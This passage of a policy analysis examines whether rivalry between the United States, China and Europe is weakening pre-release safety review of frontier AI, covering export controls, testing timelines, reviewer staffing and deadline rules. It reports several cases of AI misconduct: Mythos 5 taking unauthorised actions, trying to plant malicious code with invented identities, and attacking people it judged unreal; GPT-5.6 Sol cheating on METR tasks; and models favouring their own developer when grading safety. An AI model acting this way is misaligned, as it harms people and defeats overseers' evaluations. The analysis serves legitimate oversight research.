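The clearest sequence of matching moves concerns foreign access to models. On 12 June the American government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions or licences for advanced Chinese models. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. By late October China had adopted new AI export controls, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) says they don't mean the end of open-weight releases.

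The timing suggests that China was responding, but it also had its own reasons to act. OODA Loop describes the aim as slowing the acquisition of advanced technology. RANE says Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, so Chinese officials had something valuable to protect. Export controls can also reduce misuse abroad without improving testing. If two governments copied each other's controls, they would be competing to restrict access rather than to improve safety review.

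Britain, an American ally, is the best example of a government holding back review because of another's policy. In February 2025 *The Guardian*, citing people in the governing Labour Party, reported that British ministers had delayed an AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The bill had been expected to require companies to submit large models for testing by the AI Security Institute. Britain seems to have worried much more about its relationship with Washington and its appeal to AI companies than about beating the United States to a new capability.

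Governments have copied stricter ideas too. GCSP reports that South Korea now uses roughly the threshold in Biden's 2023 order as a reference point, and that TC260's framework has a tier for advanced systems near that threshold. The threshold has therefore outlasted the American order. But a threshold is easy for a government to adopt, and what a developer has to do after crossing it matters more.

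GCSP argues that the major powers are converging on testing AI for a short list of extreme dangers before release. The list is similar in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, but the duties attached to it differ. Europe has binding rules, the American order is voluntary and covers only hacking, and GCSP's main Chinese example is a Shanghai AI Laboratory framework that doesn't bind other developers. Governments can also share concerns because they have seen the same evidence. All of them could read about Mythos and OpenAI's escaped agents, and each might have reacted the same way even if the others had done nothing.

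American and British testers have begun to examine Chinese models. Their joint evaluation found that Kimi K3 was roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. The evaluation somewhat resembles EASA's second review of the 737 MAX, except that the testers had no power to keep an open-weight model off the market.

### A different pattern for each danger

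China, Europe and the United States have not cut their reviews of severe dangers one after another, as they would in a general race to the bottom. Most of the formal changes in 2026 added some testing or at least acknowledged more risks. Nobody has found a case in which China relaxed its tests because the United States had relaxed its own, or the reverse.

The three are moving in the same direction on cyberattacks, mostly because models have become visibly better at hacking. There is only weak evidence of a race to the top, in which one government raises its standards because another did. Concern about biological weapons and loss of control has also grown in China, but so far it has led to guidance and voluntary testing there, while Europe already imposes legal duties.

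China would probably review political content just as closely if it had no foreign competitors, and neither the United States nor the European Union has shown any wish to copy that process. Competition has most clearly loosened the rules for everyday uses such as hiring and credit, because the European Union postponed its requirements for these uses partly to help its companies.

Fear of falling behind has influenced governments more than the example of a rival's rules has. China softened its 2023 draft while it was catching up with ChatGPT, and Trump rejected the 90-day testing period to protect the American lead. Neither government waited for its rival to lower a standard. A promise by China to test its models more strictly might therefore reassure American officials less than they imply when they ask whether China would do the same.

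## Which of these findings apply to frontier AI

Foreign rivalry can cause harm by weakening AI review only if four things happen in turn: officials accept an argument for speed, review becomes shorter or narrower, reviewers miss dangers they would otherwise have found, and nobody catches those dangers afterwards in time to prevent harm. If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, all four would happen about 24% of the time. Other fields are a good guide to whether officials will shorten reviews, but a much poorer guide to how many dangers a shorter AI review would miss.

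### Can AI companies leave?

Officials in other fields have often given way to arguments about foreign competition, even when companies were unlikely to act on threats to leave. AI companies can move some of their work easily. OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and Chinese developers have trained models in Southeast Asia to use American chips that they can't import. Staff can move too. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

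But a developer can't avoid a review that applies to releases by moving abroad. If the United States required testing before anyone could offer a frontier model to American customers, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi would face the same tests as one in San Francisco. It could avoid them only by giving up those customers, or delay them by launching elsewhere first. Moving matters more for rules on development, such as a limit on how fast a company's models may improve, because a company might escape those by training its models abroad.

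The threat to leave is therefore a weak reason to shorten a pre-release review. But the fear that a rival will get ahead has already had some effect. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the June order as making some concessions to that fear.

Officials who accept the speed argument in general may also not apply it when a particular model worries them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that by late June the voluntary testing programme had, in practice, become compulsory approval. The government had already forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

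### How long outside evaluators get

Deadlines for drug reviews changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, and Congress funded more reviewers at the same time. Outside AI evaluators usually work to a launch date that the developer picks, and they get no extra staff when that date is tighter. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations. This protects its independence, but it also means a rushed developer can't pay it to hire more people.

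The table gives some of the periods collected by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
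| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these testing periods are shorter than the 20 working days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. The list has gaps because developers often don't disclose how long testers had. miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The list also doesn't show a steady decline in testing time. The British institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with the two earlier Claude models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

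Nothing in the list connects the short testing periods with China. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review of Anthropic's safety report, points to the pace of releases, which had reached one every month or two. Its author thought a few days was not enough for outside testers, but expected that proper testing would have supported the model's release.

Short testing periods force testers to leave things out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, and that they mostly find obvious weaknesses.

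Developers' own reviews also have gaps. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. The model performed too poorly for Anthropic to trust the result, and the company had no replacement test ready. It ran another demanding check, for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning, on a version that wasn't final.

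### When a foreign tester gets no time at all

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had been allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though only selected American organisations could use it.

National rivalry may have contributed to weaker safety review of frontier AI. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it a month later. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a policy meant to protect American technology has made review less independent.

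Other explanations are possible. The British institute had recently reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened security. METR, an outside evaluator, still tested Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some sensitive work.

### Twelve tests and three reviewers

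More staff can sometimes make up for less time. Suppose a review has twelve tests, and each takes one reviewer 10 working days. If the deadline is 30 working days away, each reviewer can finish three tests, so a team of three would finish nine and drop the other three. A fourth reviewer could run those three tests by the same deadline.

If the limit is 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, the three reviewers finish only six tests. In the three working days that the British institute had for Opus 4.6, they would supply nine reviewer-days, too few for one test. Forty reviewers could supply 120 reviewer-days in that time, but they probably couldn't finish the work, because somebody has to build a test before anyone can run it, and testers often need to see one result before they know what to try next.

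It also matters which three tests the reviewers drop. They will be tempted to keep the standard ones, which are ready to run and allow comparison with earlier models, and drop the ones designed for new dangers. Cutting that quarter of the tests might reduce the review's value by much more than a quarter.

Developers already use AI to do much of the testing, which could make short reviews more thorough. But a model may be too lenient when it scores models from its own developer. Anthropic asked several of its models to score the safety of an AI's recorded behaviour, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each record. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the records labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism.

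### Judging evidence and producing it

When the FDA starts to review a drug, the main trials are usually over, so a shorter review gives its staff less time to think about the evidence but doesn't reduce the amount of evidence they have. AI reviewers often have to produce the evidence themselves, so a shorter review can leave them with less of it.

Ticong reports that the British institute recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs of Mythos 5 and other models, or about 8%. If every run had that chance of an unauthorised action, a team with time for 30 runs would see at least one about 92% of the time, while a team with time for 10 would see one only 57% of the time. For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, even 30 runs would reveal it only 3% of the time.

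This suggests that rushing an AI review could do more damage than rushing a drug review. But AI testing is also easier to speed up, because testers can do many runs at once on more computers, while a drug company can't learn in a week what happens to patients after a year. Developers could also finish most of the testing before the official review begins, as Pfizer did with its vaccine trial. The reviewer would then need less time, but it would have to see the full results and repeat some of the tests. Otherwise, it could become as dependent on the developer as the FAA was on Boeing.

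More testing time doesn't help much if the tests stop working. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how many hours they would take a skilled human. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

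Testers' access to a model can matter as much as the time they have. Charnock and colleagues write that testers who can examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it on their own data, can find abilities they would miss by only questioning it. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' claims that they can keep a model under control. Testers could therefore find more in two weeks with good access than in a month without it, although deeper access also gives outsiders more chances to leak a company's secrets.

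### Does approval regulation suit frontier AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug deadlines, and Carson Ezell asked whether governments should license frontier models as they license drugs. By approval regulation they mean a system in which a company must run certain experiments, and the government decides partly from the results whether to allow the product. They thought that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

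- **The product is hard to define.** A developer can update a model or give it new tools after approval, and it is unclear when that makes it a new product.
- **Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.** A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but there is no comparable way to estimate how often a future model will escape human control.
- **The harm can spread.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while a model can help one person hurt thousands who never used it.
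- **Many organisations are involved.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval regulation. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

Other proposals offer partial answers. *Certified Safe* supports approval but says governments should put several other measures in place before applying it to frontier models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that only a few firms build frontier systems, which makes them easier to oversee without a huge new agency. This weakens the objection about the number of organisations, at least for the original developer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that agencies could write flexible rules, which would help with a product that keeps changing.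 It also calls for developers to make a safety case before development begins, but at that stage nobody can test the model.

The lack of reliable probabilities is the most serious of the four problems for the speed argument. An FDA reviewer who needs more time can point to a trial result and explain what is missing. If there is no agreed test for loss of control, an AI reviewer who wants another month may have only a suspicion to justify delaying a scheduled launch. A published standard would help, but companies and the public can't hold officials to the American framework while it remains secret.

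### What happens after release

Nobody keeps records for AI like those that let researchers compare drugs approved near a deadline with other drugs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases, but they range from self-driving car crashes to bias in hiring. A list like this can't show whether models with short reviews cause more harm unless someone also records how long each review took and how many people used the model.

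Outside evaluators could supply some of this information, but they don't always publish everything they learn. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), left out some unflattering claims that METR couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which may have made them more willing to take part but makes it harder to tell hurried developers from careful ones.

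Whether anyone can fix a missed danger depends a lot on how the developer released the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, switching it off can be quicker than withdrawing a drug that patients already have at home. Nobody can recall published weights, so discovering a danger after their release may do little good. Even a quick shutdown can't undo a cyberattack or take back instructions that someone has already saved.

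Testers caught a problem with Mythos 5 after its release. During the British institute's July evaluation, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had switched off some safeguards and given the model internet access, so the test didn't reflect normal use.

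*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later recreated the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In Anthropic's own later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from about 80% with Mythos 5. Discovering a problem after release can therefore lead to a better model, though 30% is still high.

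A country that approves a drug late can learn from patients abroad. The developer of the most capable model can't do this, because nobody has used a model as capable. It can gain a little experience by first releasing the model to a small group of vetted companies. But they will probably use it more responsibly than the public would, so a month without incidents is only modest evidence of safety.

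### What should happen at the deadline?

A deadline does less damage if the law has a good rule for unfinished reviews. In the example with three reviewers, the team completes nine of the twelve tests in 30 working days and needs 10 more working days, or 30 reviewer-days, to finish the other three.

| Rule | What happens on day 31 | Who gains if the review is slow | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
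| Automatic approval | The developer may release the model with three tests undone | The developer | Nobody ever runs the missing tests |
| Automatic refusal | The developer can't release the model and must apply again | Anyone who wants to stop the model | A reviewer can block a safe model by doing nothing |
| Extension with published reasons | The team continues and finishes on day 40 | Nobody gains much, if extensions are limited | One extension follows another |

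Automatic approval at the deadline gives the developer a reason to delay the review. It could hand over the model late, or supply a new version on day 20 so that earlier results no longer count. Automatic refusal gives the developer a reason to cooperate, because it needs the tests finished. But it also puts more pressure on the reviewer, who may approve a doubtful model on day 30 to avoid a public dispute with the company and its political allies. The FDA could reject drugs at its deadline and still approved many just before it, which suggests that this risk is real.

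Publishing the reasons for an extension also shows what caused the delay. If a reviewer blames a staff shortage for three reviews in a row, legislators can see that they need to hire a fourth person. If the reviewer reports that the developer kept changing the model, the developer has to explain why. The reviewer should describe unfinished tests only in general terms, so that attackers don't learn which weaknesses nobody has checked.

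The best rule depends on how reversible a mistake would be. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should have to wait until the tests are finished. For a model that stays on the company's computers, a single extension with a limited release to vetted users would often be enough.

### Which parts of review are most likely to weaken

If governments shorten reviews without adding staff, reviewers will probably narrow the range of tests first, keeping the standard ones and postponing any they would have to build for new dangers. This prediction would be wrong if outside testers with only a few days began to publish new kinds of tests as often as testers with several weeks.

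Safety reviews are most likely to get shorter when a rival seems close and there has been no recent accident. Outsiders can notice this more easily than other ways of weakening a review, as long as developers publish how long testers had. A serious accident would probably make reviews longer again, at least for the type of danger involved.

Reviewers are more likely to accept weaker evidence if the standard is secret or if they haven't written down in advance what counts as a pass. A reviewer under pressure can then pass an ambiguous result, and outsiders may never find out.

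If governments treat frontier models mainly as national security assets, foreign reviewers will probably lose access before domestic ones do. The British institute's exclusion may be an early example. It would look more like a temporary dispute if the institute regained access to new American models while competition with China remained as intense.

Officials want to be able to act soon after a frightening incident, so that is when arguments for speed are least likely to remove the power to block a release. These arguments are more likely to weaken that power through the details of a deadline, such as automatic approval when a review isn't finished in time.
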